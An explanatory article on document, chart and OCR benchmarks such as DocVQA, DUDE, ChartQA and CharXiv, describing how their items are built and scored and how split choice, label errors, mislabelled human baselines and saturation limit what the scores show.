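# Chart, document and OCR benchmarks: what they measure, and how saturation and label errors limit them

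## What a document or chart benchmark is and how it produces a score

A document or chart benchmark is a fixed set of images (scanned letters, invoices, tables, graphs), each with a question about the image or an instruction to transcribe it. The benchmark's makers record a correct answer for every case and publish a rule for comparing a model's output with that answer. Applying the rule to a model's outputs on the whole set produces a single score, usually a percentage. When a company announces that its newest model reads documents better than a rival's, the evidence is usually a few of these scores. Most of the models tested are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

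These benchmarks grew out of research on optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into machine-readable text. Researchers tended to build a separate tool for each job, such as recognising characters or extracting tables. In *DocVQA*, Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020) complained that these tools were "blind to the end-purpose" of the information, and proposed a test made of ordinary questions a person might ask about a page. DocVQA became a standard test of document reading, and its design is a good model for an invented example.

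### From a scanned invoice to a place on a leaderboard

Suppose the makers of a benchmark scan an invoice that lists a subtotal of $1,190.00, sales tax of $94.50 and a total due of $1,284.50. A paid worker looks at the scan, writes the question "What is the total due?" and types the answer, "$1,284.50". The image, question and answer make up one item, or test case. The benchmark compares every model's output with the typed answer, which is called the reference answer.

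Mathew and colleagues added a check at this stage. They had told workers to copy answers word for word from the page. A second worker then answered each question without seeing the first answer. If the two answers did not match exactly, the researchers reviewed the item and accepted, edited or dropped it. The invoice would have gone to review if the second worker had typed "1284.50", but the check would have missed the error if both workers had made the same mistake.

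When a developer runs the test, the model receives the image and the question, usually with an instruction to answer briefly, and a program scores the text it returns. DocVQA's main scoring rule is average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which gives full credit for an exact match and partial credit for a near match. Its designers chose ANLS because OCR software makes small errors, and they did not want a model to lose all credit for one wrong character. Under the rules of DocVQA's *Challenge 2020*, letter case does not matter but spaces do. If the correct answer is "$1,284.50", a model that returns exactly that earns 1, while one that returns "$1,234.50" has one of nine characters wrong and earns 8/9, or about 0.89, even though the amount is wrong.

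Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built the CharXiv test from charts in scientific papers and use a language model, GPT-4o, to decide whether each answer is right or wrong. They avoided exact matching because people can type the same Greek letter or formula in several ways.

The program then averages the marks over all items to get the official score, which follows the benchmark's own rule and can differ from the score a careful human marker would give. DocVQA's test set has 5,188 questions, so the invoice would account for about 0.02 of a percentage point. If a hypothetical Model A averages 0.960 and Model B averages 0.950, A appears above B on the leaderboard, the public table that ranks systems by official score. DocVQA's ranking goes back to a competition at a 2020 computer vision conference. *Document Visual Question Answering Challenge 2020* (Mathew, Tito and colleagues, 2020) presents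 the results of that competition.

The one-point gap between A and B is a net difference of about 52 questions' worth of credit. With simple right-or-wrong marking, A might have correctly answered 200 questions that B missed, and missed 148 that B got right. On smaller tests, one point represents fewer questions, such as 25 on the 2,500-question test set of ChartQA, a widely used chart benchmark, and 10 on the 1,000 CharXiv reasoning questions with published answers.

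### Pages, charts and transcription

The invoice question is one of a family of short questions about a page, usually answered with a few words or a number that the page already contains. In DocVQA, questions average about eight words and answers about two, and many of the answers are dates, titles, page numbers or totals. The model has to find the right text, which on a form or letter depends a good deal on layout. The invoice, for example, has both a subtotal and a total, and the model can tell them apart only by the label beside each figure.

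The answer to a short question about a chart often can't be read directly from the image. In one example from *ChartQA*, Masry, Do and colleagues (2022) show a line chart of opinions about Brazil's economy and ask which year has the most divergent opinions. To answer "2015", a system must estimate the distance between two lines at every year, find the largest distance and read the year off the axis. The researchers classified 300 of their human-written questions and found that 76% needed a similar combination of steps. A wrong answer can therefore come from misreading the chart or from bad arithmetic, and the official score doesn't distinguish between the two.

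In transcription tasks, the model gets no question and must reproduce the text in the image, which may be a single word on a street sign or an entire page. Document parsing means converting a whole page into structured text, with its tables, formulas and reading order. For the invoice, the correct output would contain the firm's address, the four jobs as rows of a table, and the totals in their proper place. Scoring usually involves counting the edits needed to turn the model's output into the reference text.

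*DISCO* (Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues, 2026) used such a count on 500 handwriting samples and showed how much a score can depend on the wording of the instruction. Replacing a general instruction with one written for handwriting reversed the ranking of two models. The character error rate of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 17.5% to 8.0%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, rose from 16.3% to 20.1%.

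### Two routes from image to answer

A system can get from the scanned invoice to "$1,284.50" in two ways. In an OCR pipeline, OCR software converts the scan into text, and a language model answers the question from that text alone. A vision-language model answers directly from the image.

The best early DocVQA systems were pipelines. Mathew and colleagues ran commercial OCR software on each page, joined the recognised words into one string from top left to bottom right, and trained BERT, a language model of the time, to mark where the answer began and ended in the string. Their best version matched a reference answer exactly on 55.8% of the test questions, against 94.4% for human volunteers. Part of this gap came from the OCR step. Only about 77% of the test answers appeared as a sequence of words in the OCR output, which limited the score of any system that copied its answers from there.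 Joining the words into a string also discards their positions on the page. On the invoice, "Total due" and its amount may sit at opposite ends of a line but have other text between them in the string.

A vision-language model keeps the layout, but it needs enough resolution to read fine print and may produce text that isn't on the page where the scan is unclear. Benkirane and colleagues compared this direct approach with OCR pipelines on samples of fewer than 500 items from each of several benchmarks, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. On single pages from DocVQA, the best direct setup scored 90.8% and the best OCR pipeline 87.6%. On DUDE, a set of multi-page documents, the pipeline led by 56.2% to 49.8%. The DocVQA gap amounts to at most 16 questions, and replacing one commercial OCR product with another moved the pipeline's score by 3.3 points, slightly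 more than the gap. The models tested are also no longer current. The pipeline's lead on DUDE is larger than the direct setup's lead on DocVQA, which is a reason to doubt that either approach is better for documents in general.

The distinction matters for reading published scores, because developers sometimes give a model text that other software has already extracted. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 included results on OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 difficult questions about old US Treasury bulletins. With the documents supplied as extracted text, Fable 5.1 scored 69.0% and the earlier Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1%. Databricks, which created the test, had measured 57.9% for Claude Fable 5 with the documents supplied as images. The gap between 69.0% and 57.9% mostly reflects test conditions. Anthropic warned that parsing the original files gives substantially lower scores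 for every model, and the two companies' setups may have differed in other ways.

### Training, validation and test splits

Benchmark makers usually divide their items into splits. Developers may train a model on the training split, use the validation split to compare versions and adjust settings, and keep the test split for the final measurement. Mathew and colleagues divided DocVQA at random into 39,463 training questions, 5,349 validation questions and 5,188 test questions. The test questions are kept separate because a model trained on an invoice and its answer can return "$1,284.50" from memory, and a correct answer then doesn't show how well the model would handle a new invoice.

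Many benchmark makers hide the test answers for the same reason. Wang and colleagues released the answers for CharXiv's 1,000 validation charts but kept those for the other 1,323 private. To get a score on a hidden test set, a developer uploads the model's outputs to the organisers' server. DocVQA (2025) scheduled its 2026 competition's validation set for January and the test set, on its evaluation server, for March.

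Many published scores come from the validation split. Its answers are public, so developers can score a model on their own machines as soon as it is finished, and as often as they like. A company with an unreleased model probably also prefers not to send its outputs to someone else's server. Once the first scores for a benchmark come from the validation split, later scores must too if they are to be comparable. CharXiv set this precedent in its own paper, where the main results table covers the 1,000 public charts.

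The drawback is that public answers can end up in training data, by accident or otherwise. The terms that IAPR, the International Association for Pattern Recognition, posted for the 2021 DocVQA competition allowed extra training data but forbade training on the validation set. Such a rule doesn't apply to a company that gathers training text and images from the web without entering the competition. Hiding the test answers protects better, though perhaps not perfectly. In *DocVQA Test Set Data Validation Inquiry*, posted on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, Ryoo72 asked why someone's copy of the DocVQA test set included answers when the organisers had never released any.

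Even without any leak, the validation and test splits contain different questions, so a model scores slightly differently on each. Mathew and colleagues' best BERT system matched 54.5% of the validation answers and 55.8% of the test answers, and a smaller version scored 45.6% and 47.6%. Comparing one model's validation score with another's test score can therefore produce a gap of a point or two between equally good systems.

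### Saturation and label errors

A benchmark is useful for comparison only while better models score visibly higher on it. It is saturated when the leading models score so close together, near the maximum, that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 text-based benchmarks, defines saturation as the loss of a benchmark's ability to reliably tell the best models apart. It adds that saturation is not necessarily bad news, since it may mean that models have solved the task, provided the test measured what it was supposed to measure.

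Wrong reference answers make a benchmark's scores harder to interpret. Suppose the worker who labelled the invoice had typed the subtotal, $1,190.00, instead of the total, and the second worker had made the same mistake. The item would then contain a label error, which is a reference answer that is wrong, incomplete or unsupported by the image. The benchmark would give credit for the subtotal and none for the correct total. An item can also be faulty because its question is ambiguous. If the invoice also gave a higher total for payment after 30 days, two answers would be defensible, and the benchmark might list only one. Label noise is the share of a benchmark's items with either kind of fault.

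Even a modest rate of label errors matters. If 2% of DocVQA's test questions had wrong reference answers, that would be about 104 questions, twice as many as it takes to change a score by one point. Under all-or-nothing marking, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 98%, and a model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

The DatologyAI Team (2026) go further in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, arguing that improvements of a few percent on vision-language benchmarks more plausibly reflect quirks of the tests than real gains in ability. That is a strong claim to make about every benchmark. Their most striking figure, 42% of items discarded for wrong labels, ambiguity or poor image quality, comes from a set of driving scenes. The correct reading of a clean scan of a typed letter is much less open to dispute. How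 far the claim holds for documents and charts depends on each benchmark's error rate.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers, the most visible users of benchmarks, publish results with each new model and change which tests they report as old ones lose their value. In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic listed CharXiv's reasoning questions among the image tests it traditionally reports. It also added newer tests, including GDP.pdf, a test on dense business documents where models still had substantial room to improve. Developers also run benchmarks during training to decide which version of a model to keep. The DatologyAI Team cites a report that evaluation took nearly 20% of the computing budget for the later training stages of OLMo 3, an open language model.

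Researchers use the same scores to judge whether the field is advancing and which methods deserve more work, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* notes that benchmark results also inform regulation. A firm choosing a model to process 100,000 invoices a year could expect about a thousand fewer wrong totals from Model A than from Model B if the one-point gap carried over to its own invoices. But DocVQA's pages come from the archives of the tobacco, food, drug, fossil fuel and chemical industries, and most date from between 1960 and 2000. The gap might mean that Model A reads all kinds of documents better, or it might come from the choice of split, the wording of the instruction, or a few dozen questions with faulty answers.

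## Questions about documents: DocVQA and the tests that followed it

### Where DocVQA's pages and questions come from

DocVQA contains 50,000 questions about 12,767 page images. The pages come from 6,071 documents in the Industry Documents Library, an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, that groups its holdings by industry. Mathew and colleagues picked the pages by hand, preferring tables, forms, lists and figures to plain prose. Many of the library's scans had been converted to pure black and white, which damaged the images. The researchers tried to avoid these scans so that poor image quality would not limit models' performance, and they used many documents from the food and nutrition collections, which had more undamaged scans.

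These choices made the test cleaner than the archive and in some ways narrower. The most frequent non-numeric answers include "Dr. William J. Darby", "The Nutrition Foundation, Inc." and "Vanderbilt University", all from one small area of American nutrition research. Because the split was random and each source document supplied about two pages on average, pages from the same report may appear in both the training and test splits. A model trained on DocVQA's training questions may therefore have already seen some of the names and forms in the test, an advantage it would not have on a bank's loan files.

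Remote workers wrote up to ten questions per page and could record more than one acceptable answer to each. A second worker could flag a question as ambiguous or badly worded, and the researchers left out flagged questions. Only 35,362 of DocVQA's 50,000 questions are distinct, because workers often asked for the date or the page number.

The second worker also gave each question one or more of nine labels, which Mathew and colleagues list as figure, form, table/list, layout, running text, photograph, handwritten, yes/no and other. Most of these labels record where on the page the answer is, rather than what a model has to do with the information. A high score on the table questions therefore shows that a model can find the right cell, but not that it can add up a column.

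### Finding a string and copying it

Workers had to copy each DocVQA answer word for word from the image, so the dataset page describes the answer as "always a single span of text". The rule probably had a few exceptions, since "yes" and "no" are among the fifteen most common non-numeric answers, but it holds for nearly all of the test.

One DocVQA item shows a letter with the question "What date is seen on the seal at the top of the letter?" and the reference answer "23 sep 1970". Mathew and colleagues describe the skill being tested as interpreting text within the layout and structure of a document. Here, the model has to find the seal and copy the date on it. Layout matters because a letter usually carries its own date as well. But the model doesn't have to calculate anything or search a second page, and it can rely on the answer being there. DocVQA therefore would not reveal whether a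 model invents a due date for an invoice that has none, which is a serious fault.

DocVQA therefore favours models that recognise text accurately and match it to the right label or position, mostly on a single page of English. Buyers need this skill for many office tasks, but the scores are often reported as "document understanding", which is a much broader ability.

The first systems did poorly even on this. Besides the BERT pipelines, Mathew and colleagues tried two models built to read signs and labels in photographs. One of them, LoRRA, could return only a stored answer from the training data or a single word copied from the page, so it could not produce an unfamiliar two-word name. The best BERT system had an ANLS of 0.665. Nine teams entered the challenge that ran from March to May 2020 and scored from 0.30 to 0.85.

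### The human score of 94.36

Leaderboards often list a human score of 94.36 for DocVQA. This is the volunteers' accuracy, the percentage of their answers that exactly matched a reference answer. Mathew and colleagues reported the volunteers' ANLS separately, as 0.981. Papers With Code 2's *Visual Question Answering (VQA) on DocVQA test*, a community-run copy of an archived leaderboard, lists the accuracy as an ANLS of 0.9436 and ranks "Human" first on that basis.

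Most of the volunteers' misses were probably small, which would explain the difference between the two figures. Their answers failed to match on 5.64% of the questions, or about 293, but lost only 0.019 of the available credit. The non-matching answers therefore received about two-thirds of full credit on average, which suggests an extra word or a different abbreviation more often than a misread page. By the same calculation, the best BERT system's non-matching answers received about a quarter of full credit on average, so many of them were nothing like the reference.

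The mislabelling matters when models score between the two human figures. LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists several models between 0.952 and 0.964. All of them beat the mislabelled human figure of 0.9436, but none reaches 0.981, the human score on the same measure. The best model falls 0.036 short of a perfect score, nearly twice the volunteers' shortfall of 0.019. Any claim that these models read DocVQA's pages better than people do rests on comparing two different measures.

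The volunteers' score of 0.981 partly reflects how closely their phrasing matched the annotators'. A model can learn the annotators' phrasing from the training questions, so 0.981 is not a natural limit on reading ability.

### InfographicVQA: graphics, counting and arithmetic

An infographic is a poster-like image that combines short text with charts, icons and maps. Mathew, Bagal and colleagues (2021) built *InfographicVQA* from 5,485 of them, which they found by searching the web for the word "infographics". The images come from 2,594 web domains, so their sources are far more varied than DocVQA's single archive.

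Writing the questions was harder than finding the images. In a trial on a crowdsourcing platform, more than 40% of the question-answer pairs were noisy, partly because workers couldn't tell from written instructions what kinds of questions the researchers wanted. The team then ran online training sessions, gave applicants a quiz and hired 13 of them, who could send in queries as they worked and who produced 30,035 questions. According to *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering* (2021), the team also used this close contact to balance the number of questions of each type. The share of counting or arithmetic questions is therefore partly a design choice, and is weak evidence of how often readers of infographics need to count.

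A second worker answered the validation and test questions and labelled whether each required counting, arithmetic or sorting. DocVQA has no such labels. The rules for answers were also looser than DocVQA's. An answer could be a phrase from the image or the question, a list of several phrases in any order, or a number that does not appear in the image. The researchers limited this last type to numbers because they can be worded in few ways and a program can mark them reliably.

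One test question is "What percentage of workers are not working from home?" The image shows that 77% are, and the reference answer is 23%. Mathew and colleagues describe the skill as joint reasoning over layout, text, graphical elements and data visualisations. Here it means finding one number and subtracting it from 100, whereas on DocVQA finding the number would usually be enough. LayoutLM, a document model that could only copy text from the image in this experiment, answered 77%.

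Items like this are a minority, and the answer to nearly 70% of the validation and test questions is a single phrase copied from the image. That figure somewhat overstates the share of simple look-up questions, because a model may have to reason to find the right phrase. For example, the answer to "Which is the least populated continent in the world?" is "Oceania", which is printed on the image, but the model has to compare the populations first.

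Two volunteers split the test questions and matched a reference answer on 95.70% of them, with an ANLS of 0.980. That is almost the same as the human result on DocVQA, so the added arithmetic and counting seem to have made the questions little harder for people. The best early model, a version of LayoutLM, scored an ANLS of 0.272. Part of the gap came from the model's design, because it could only give answers that were a continuous piece of text on the image. It was also trained on only the 52% of training questions whose answers the researchers could locate in the OCR output.

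### DUDE: many pages and missing answers

DocVQA and InfographicVQA both limit each question to one image. A later extension of DocVQA adds neighbouring pages and, according to *BoundingDocs* (2025), contains 46,436 questions on 5,929 documents. But the extension kept the original questions, so a model has to find the right page but never has to combine information from two. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (Van Landeghem, Tito and colleagues, 2023) criticised this choice because it made the extra pages "mere distractors".

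Their own test, DUDE, has about 41,500 questions on some 5,000 English documents, which average nearly six pages. The team searched three public collections, including the Internet Archive, using keywords for each kind of document they wanted. The documents date from 1860 to 2022 and include medical, legal, technical and financial material.

Freelancers wrote most of the questions, and a second freelancer answered each one. DocVQA's makers reviewed every pair of answers that did not match exactly, but Van Landeghem and colleagues automatically accepted pairs with a similarity above 0.8. This saves work on harmless differences in wording, but it can let wrong numbers through. The readings "$1,284.50" and "$1,234.50" of the invented invoice have a similarity of about 0.89 and would have passed. Five linguists with doctorates later reviewed the test set, so the risk is greater in the training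 and validation questions.

The linguists also wrote most of DUDE's unanswerable questions, which make up about 13% of the total. One is "In which year does the Net Requirement exceed 25,000?" The document doesn't contain the answer, so the reference answer is "None". DUDE includes such questions because earlier models tended to guess. InfographicVQA had removed the 1.9% of its questions that a second worker could not answer.

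A good score on unanswerable questions alone can mislead. With four worked examples in its prompt, ChatGPT scored 77.45 out of 100 on them, the best result in the study, but some of that success probably came from declining too often. The language models tested declared 55% of the questions with freely worded answers unanswerable, when only 10% were.

DUDE is designed to test whether models can handle multi-page documents, reason over visual layout and handle unfamiliar types of document. One test question, from Van Landeghem and colleagues' supplement, is "How many pages have a signature?" The model must look at every page, recognise handwriting as a signature and keep count. A human correctly answered 2, while three of the models answered 4 and another answered 1. OCR text alone would be little help, because signatures are often illegible and a typed name doesn't prove that the page was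 signed. Many other DUDE questions are closer to DocVQA's, and for about 42% the answer is text copied from the document.

The table compares the three designs. Its ANLS figures are for test questions, and DUDE's come from a subset of 2,462 questions that the linguists annotated in detail.

| | DocVQA | InfographicVQA | DUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50,000 | 30,035 | about 41,500 |
| Material | 12,767 single pages | 5,485 infographics | about 5,000 documents |
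| Answers copied from the document | nearly all | about 70% | about 42% |
| Unanswerable questions | none | none | about 13% |
| Human ANLS | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.748 |
| Best model in the first paper, ANLS | 0.665 | 0.272 | 0.481 |

Van Landeghem and colleagues reviewed the linguists' results on DUDE case by case and attributed much of the shortfall to the format of the answers, so the low human score doesn't necessarily mean the test is much harder. An annotator who wrote "4-29-58" where the reference had "1958-04-29" got no credit. The linguists also did worse on answers copied from the document (67.58 out of 100) than on freely worded ones (81.95), which suggests that reading wasn't the main difficulty. The freely worded answers were mostly numbers, colours or yes or no, which can be written in fewer ways.

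One chart question in the supplement has the reference answer "75%". The human's answer, "75", and a model's answer, "45%", both scored 0.7 because each is one character away from the reference. A model could therefore score above 0.748 on DUDE by learning how the reference answers format dates and percentages, without reading documents any better than the linguists did. Listing several accepted answers for a question reduces this problem. In a DocVQA item hosted on Hugging Face, about who disliked the smell of cigarettes, both "nonsmokers" and the full sentence "Nonsmokers were bothered by cigarette odors" count as correct.

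DUDE scores also depend on which questions a tester selects. Benkirane and colleagues, who found that OCR pipelines scored higher than direct reading on DUDE, selected 404 of its questions. They aimed for 40% look-ups of names and similar details, 20% amounts, 15% dates, 15% yes/no questions and 10% multi-step or other questions. That mix has no category for unanswerable questions, so the pipelines' higher scores are poor evidence that they are better at detecting when a document doesn't contain the answer.

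## Questions about charts: ChartQA, CharXiv and their harder successors

DocVQA's pages nearly always contain the answer in print, but a chart may show a value only as the height of a bar or the position of a point, which the reader has to work out from the axis. Chart benchmarks differ in how often their questions require this and in how much further reasoning they require.

### One chart, four kinds of question

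Suppose a transport company publishes a line chart of tram passengers. The vertical axis has the label "Passengers (thousands)" and numbered marks, or ticks, at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. The horizontal axis runs from January to June. A red line and a blue line show two routes, and the chart prints a number only beside the last point of each line. The company plotted these values:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
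|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red route | 30 | 34 | 41 | 50 | 57 | 62 (printed) |
| Blue route | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 47 | 48 (printed) |

To answer "How many thousand passengers did the red route carry in June?", the model only has to find the label at the end of the red line and copy "62", as it would copy a total from an invoice.

The question "In which month did the red route first carry more passengers than the blue route?" requires a comparison. A person can see that the answer is April without reading any numbers, because the lines cross between March and April. A model could instead estimate the values and compare them month by month, but the routes differ by only five thousand passengers in March and three thousand in April, so a small misreading could give the wrong month.

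The question "How many thousand passengers did the red route carry in March?" requires an estimate, because the point lies just above the 40 tick and a careful reader might say 40, 41 or 42. Benchmark designers have to allow some error, as ChartQA does with its 5% tolerance, ask for a rounded answer, or avoid such questions.

A model needs several steps to answer "If the red route keeps growing at its average monthly rate since January, when will it first pass 80,000 passengers?" It must estimate January's value at 30,000, subtract that from June's 62,000, divide by five months to get 6,400, and keep adding 6,400 until the total passes 80,000 in September. A model that reads January as 32,000 gets a rate of 6,000, reaches exactly 80,000 in September and answers "October". Allowing for small numerical errors in scoring doesn't help, because the answer is a month.

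### ChartQA: two halves behind one average

Masry and colleagues took ChartQA's charts from four websites that publish statistics: Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. All are bar, line or pie charts. People wrote half of the 2,500 test questions, and a language model generated the other half.

For the human-written half, the researchers asked paid workers for questions that combined at least two operations, such as a sum and a comparison, or that referred to visual features such as colour and length. One worker asked "What is the value of the rightmost light blue bar?" Another asked in how many years a poverty rate was above 11%, which requires checking each year and counting. When a second worker answered the same questions, only 61% of the answers matched exactly. The researchers checked 500 questions by hand and found 79% agreement when they ignored typos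 and differences in wording. Where the two answers differed in substance, the researchers had to choose between them.

The generated half started from short summaries that accompany Statista's charts. T5, an early language model, picked a likely answer from a summary and then wrote a question to fit it. From a summary giving youth unemployment in the Gambia as 12.44 percent, it produced "What was the youth unemployment rate in the Gambia in 2019?" The researchers discarded any question whose answer did not appear in the chart's data table. This removed many faulty questions, but also those whose answers a reader would have to calculate. Most of the generated questions therefore only require reading an answer off the chart, like the June question about the tram chart.

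VisionTaPas, a system Masry and colleagues built for the task, scored 61.4% on the generated questions and 29.6% on the human-written ones. ChartQA's official score is the average of the two, 45.5%. The researchers also tested a version that could not subtract or divide. Its score fell by 4.8 points on the human-written questions but rose by 0.2 on the generated ones. The overall score fell by only 1.8 points, which makes the loss of two basic operations look minor.

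The average can even reverse a comparison. Of two other systems in the study, TaPas answered 31 more human-written questions correctly than VL-T5, but 38 fewer generated ones. VL-T5 therefore scored 0.28 points higher overall, although TaPas was better on the questions that need more reasoning. High averages are also ambiguous, since 90% could mean 90% on both halves, or 98% on the generated half and 82% on the human-written half.

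### CharXiv: charts from scientific papers

Wang and colleagues took CharXiv's charts from arXiv papers dated January 2020 to September 2023 in eight subjects: physics, mathematics, statistics, computer science, economics, quantitative biology, quantitative finance, and electrical engineering and systems science. Most figures in these papers are diagrams or photographs, so the researchers used an image-comparison model to find figures that resembled known charts. They sampled 750 candidates for each subject and year. Graduate students then picked one chart from each batch of ten, choosing charts that looked different from earlier picks. Removing near-duplicates and blurred or badly labelled images left 2,323 charts.

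Many of the charts contain several panels, which may share an axis or a legend. In one failure that Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, was asked for the label of a panel's horizontal axis. It replied that there was none, but the label was at the bottom of the figure, where several panels shared it.

Each chart has four descriptive questions about its basic elements and one reasoning question. The descriptive questions come from 19 fixed templates in five groups. The table gives accuracy on the 1,000 validation charts for human participants, GPT-4o and InternVL Chat V1.5, the best open model in the study (one whose weights anyone can download).

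| Group | What the templates ask for | Human | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction (7) | Title; label of each axis; first and last labelled tick on each axis | 91.4% | 82.4% | 69.6% |
| Enumeration (5) | Step between ticks on each axis; names in the legend; highest value and range of a colour scale | 91.2% | 89.2% | 53.0% |
| Counting (3) | Number of lines, legend entries and subplots | 93.4% | 85.5% | 64.6% |
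| Pattern recognition (3) | Whether lines intersect; general trend; arrangement of subplots | 95.6% | 90.2% | 53.1% |
| Compositionality (1) | Total number of labelled ticks on all axes | 92.9% | 59.8% | 5.8% |

The gap between people and models was widest on the tick-counting template, where 20 of the 24 models scored below 10%. The tram chart has five ticks on the vertical axis and six on the horizontal, so the answer would be 11. Counting them is tedious rather than difficult, but missing one tick makes the answer wrong.

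One of the four descriptive questions for each chart asks about something the chart doesn't have, and the correct reply is "Not Applicable". For the tram chart, this could be a question about the highest value on a colour scale. Eleven of the 19 templates allow this reply. A model that gave it every time would score about 25% on the descriptive questions, more than the 19.9% GPT-4o got by guessing without seeing the charts. Some models recognised certain kinds of missing elements much better than others. IDEFICS 2 Chatty, a small open model, got nearly 90% of the unanswerable questions about titles and axis labels wrong, but more than 90% of those about legends and intersecting lines right.

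The templates also come with detailed instructions. For example, if a chart has vertical axes on both sides, the model must give the label on the left. Wang and colleagues found that several models gave the right-hand label in one such case. A model can therefore read a chart correctly and still get a descriptive question wrong by not following an instruction.

### CharXiv's reasoning questions

For each chart's reasoning question, graduate students saw ten sample questions and answers from GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, and could accept one, change one or write their own. The question had to have a definite answer and require no specialist knowledge. Each answer belongs to one of four types, which the table illustrates with the tram chart. The number of validation questions of each type can be calculated from the published percentages.

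| Answer type | Example for the tram chart | Questions | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the chart | Which route grew more? (Red route) | 440 | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| Other text | Does the gap between the routes widen or narrow from January to March? (Narrow) | 99 | 77.8% | 61.6% |
| Number in the chart | Which labelled tick is closest to the red line in March? (40) | 232 | 84.9% | 47.8% |
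| Other number | To the nearest ten, how many thousand passengers did the red route gain from January to June? (30) | 229 | 83.4% | 34.5% |

GPT-4o was furthest behind people on questions whose answer is a number that does not appear in the chart, which the model has to estimate or calculate. It did best on questions answered in words that do not appear in the chart, but it got 39% of these right by guessing without seeing the chart, probably because many of them have only a few possible answers.

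On all 1,000 validation reasoning questions, GPT-4o scored 47.1%, InternVL 29.2% and human participants 80.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that automated marking or participants' mistakes may explain why people missed nearly a fifth of the questions. Wrong reference answers could also have contributed, so this human score, like DocVQA's, is not an upper limit for models.

GPT-4o did almost as well on the 1,323 test charts as on the validation set, scoring 47.0% on the reasoning questions, but GPT-4V fell from 37.1% to 33.8%. By April 2025, Princeton NLP, the research group that hosts CharXiv, was listing GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL among the models whose developers had adopted the benchmark.

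### Whether earlier chart tests overstated ability

Wang and colleagues argued that older tests had made models look better than they were. FigureQA and DVQA used software-generated charts and template-based questions. ChartQA used real charts, but they came from four websites, each with a fairly uniform style. Developers of open models often trained on these benchmarks' training splits, so the test charts and questions closely resembled the ones their models had been trained on.

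The evidence that the older tests overstated models' ability is strongest for open models. Several open models scored higher than commercial ones on 174 questions from the three older tests, but all of them fell behind the best commercial models on CharXiv's reasoning questions. When the researchers altered the questions or swapped the charts in the older set, one open model's score dropped by 34.5 points, while the commercial models' scores changed little. The commercial models' lower scores on CharXiv are weaker evidence that the older tests overstated their ability, because CharXiv also asks harder questions.

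### ChartQAPro: more kinds of charts and questions

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading Anthropic model in 2024, scored 90.5% on ChartQA. In *ChartQAPro*, Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) asked whether such scores meant that models had solved chart reading. Ahmed Masry had also led the work on ChartQA. *ChartQAPro* criticised the earlier benchmark because it had few sources and only three types of chart, many values were printed directly on the bars and lines, and most questions needed only a look-up or simple arithmetic. It also criticised CharXiv for taking all its charts from scientific papers.

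ChartQAPro has 1,341 charts from 157 online sources, including 258 dashboards (screens that combine several charts and figures) and 190 infographics. Some charts come with a paragraph of text that a model may need to answer the question. The 1,948 questions fall into five groups:

- 1,081 reasoning questions, which ask for calculations or an analysis of trends.
- 311 conversational questions, which depend on earlier questions and answers. After the June question about the tram chart, "And the blue route?" would be one.
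- 244 fact-checking questions, which ask whether a claim about the chart is true or false.
- 214 multiple-choice questions with four options.
- 98 hypothetical questions, which add an assumption to the data, as the question about passing 80,000 passengers does.

Some questions have no answer in the chart, and the model must reply "unanswerable". The published averages imply that these make up about 19% of the total. An example for the tram chart might be "How many passengers travelled in July?", which is a more natural question than CharXiv's template about a missing colour scale.

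Researchers wrote some of the questions, asked GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to generate more, and then removed or rewrote the easy and unclear ones. In the final review, a second researcher's answers initially matched the recorded answers 66% of the time. Each pair of researchers then discussed their disagreements until they settled on an answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.8% on ChartQAPro when prompted to reason step by step, 34.7 points below its ChartQA result. When prompted for the answer alone, it scored 43.6%. The 55.8% is only slightly below the 60.2% it scored on CharXiv's reasoning questions.

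The overall score again hides differences between types of question. Claude scored 57.6% on answerable questions and 48.0% on unanswerable ones, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.4% and 63.1%. Claude finished ahead overall, by 55.8% to 53.7%, mainly because most questions are answerable. A firm that wants a model to flag when a chart lacks the requested information would have had reason to prefer Gemini. On fact-checking questions, Claude scored 65.2%, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing "true" or "false" at random.

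The human score of 85.0% comes from one graduate student who answered 50 questions of each type. It is a simple average of the five types, whereas the models' scores give more weight to types with more questions. With the models' weighting, the student's score would be about 84%. The student scored only 70.4% on hypothetical questions, which is unsurprising because these can ask for forecasts, and two sensible forecasting methods can give different answers.

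### ChartMuseum: separating reading from looking

A model can do well on many chart questions by reading the printed text and reasoning in words. In *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how well this approach works on ChartQA. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write down all the text on each chart, such as titles and printed values, without seeing the question. It could note colours but was not to estimate values from bar heights or point positions. The model then answered the questions from these notes, without the image.

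It scored 74.1% on ChartQA this way, compared with 87.4% when it could see the charts. Most of its success on ChartQA therefore required only the text and colours in the picture. On ChartMuseum, the researchers' own benchmark, it scored 15.2% the same way, compared with 61.3% with the images.

Tang and colleagues distinguish textual reasoning, which works on words and numbers read from the chart, from visual reasoning, which relies on shapes, positions and colours. Copying "62" from the tram chart is textual, while seeing where the lines cross is visual. ChartMuseum has 1,162 questions on 928 images from 184 websites, and the 1,000 test questions divide into four categories:

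| Category | Test questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly textual | 123 | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Either approach works | 234 | 70.1% | 54.3% |
| Both needed | 133 | 64.7% | 53.4% |
| Mainly visual | 510 | 53.3% | 37.1% |

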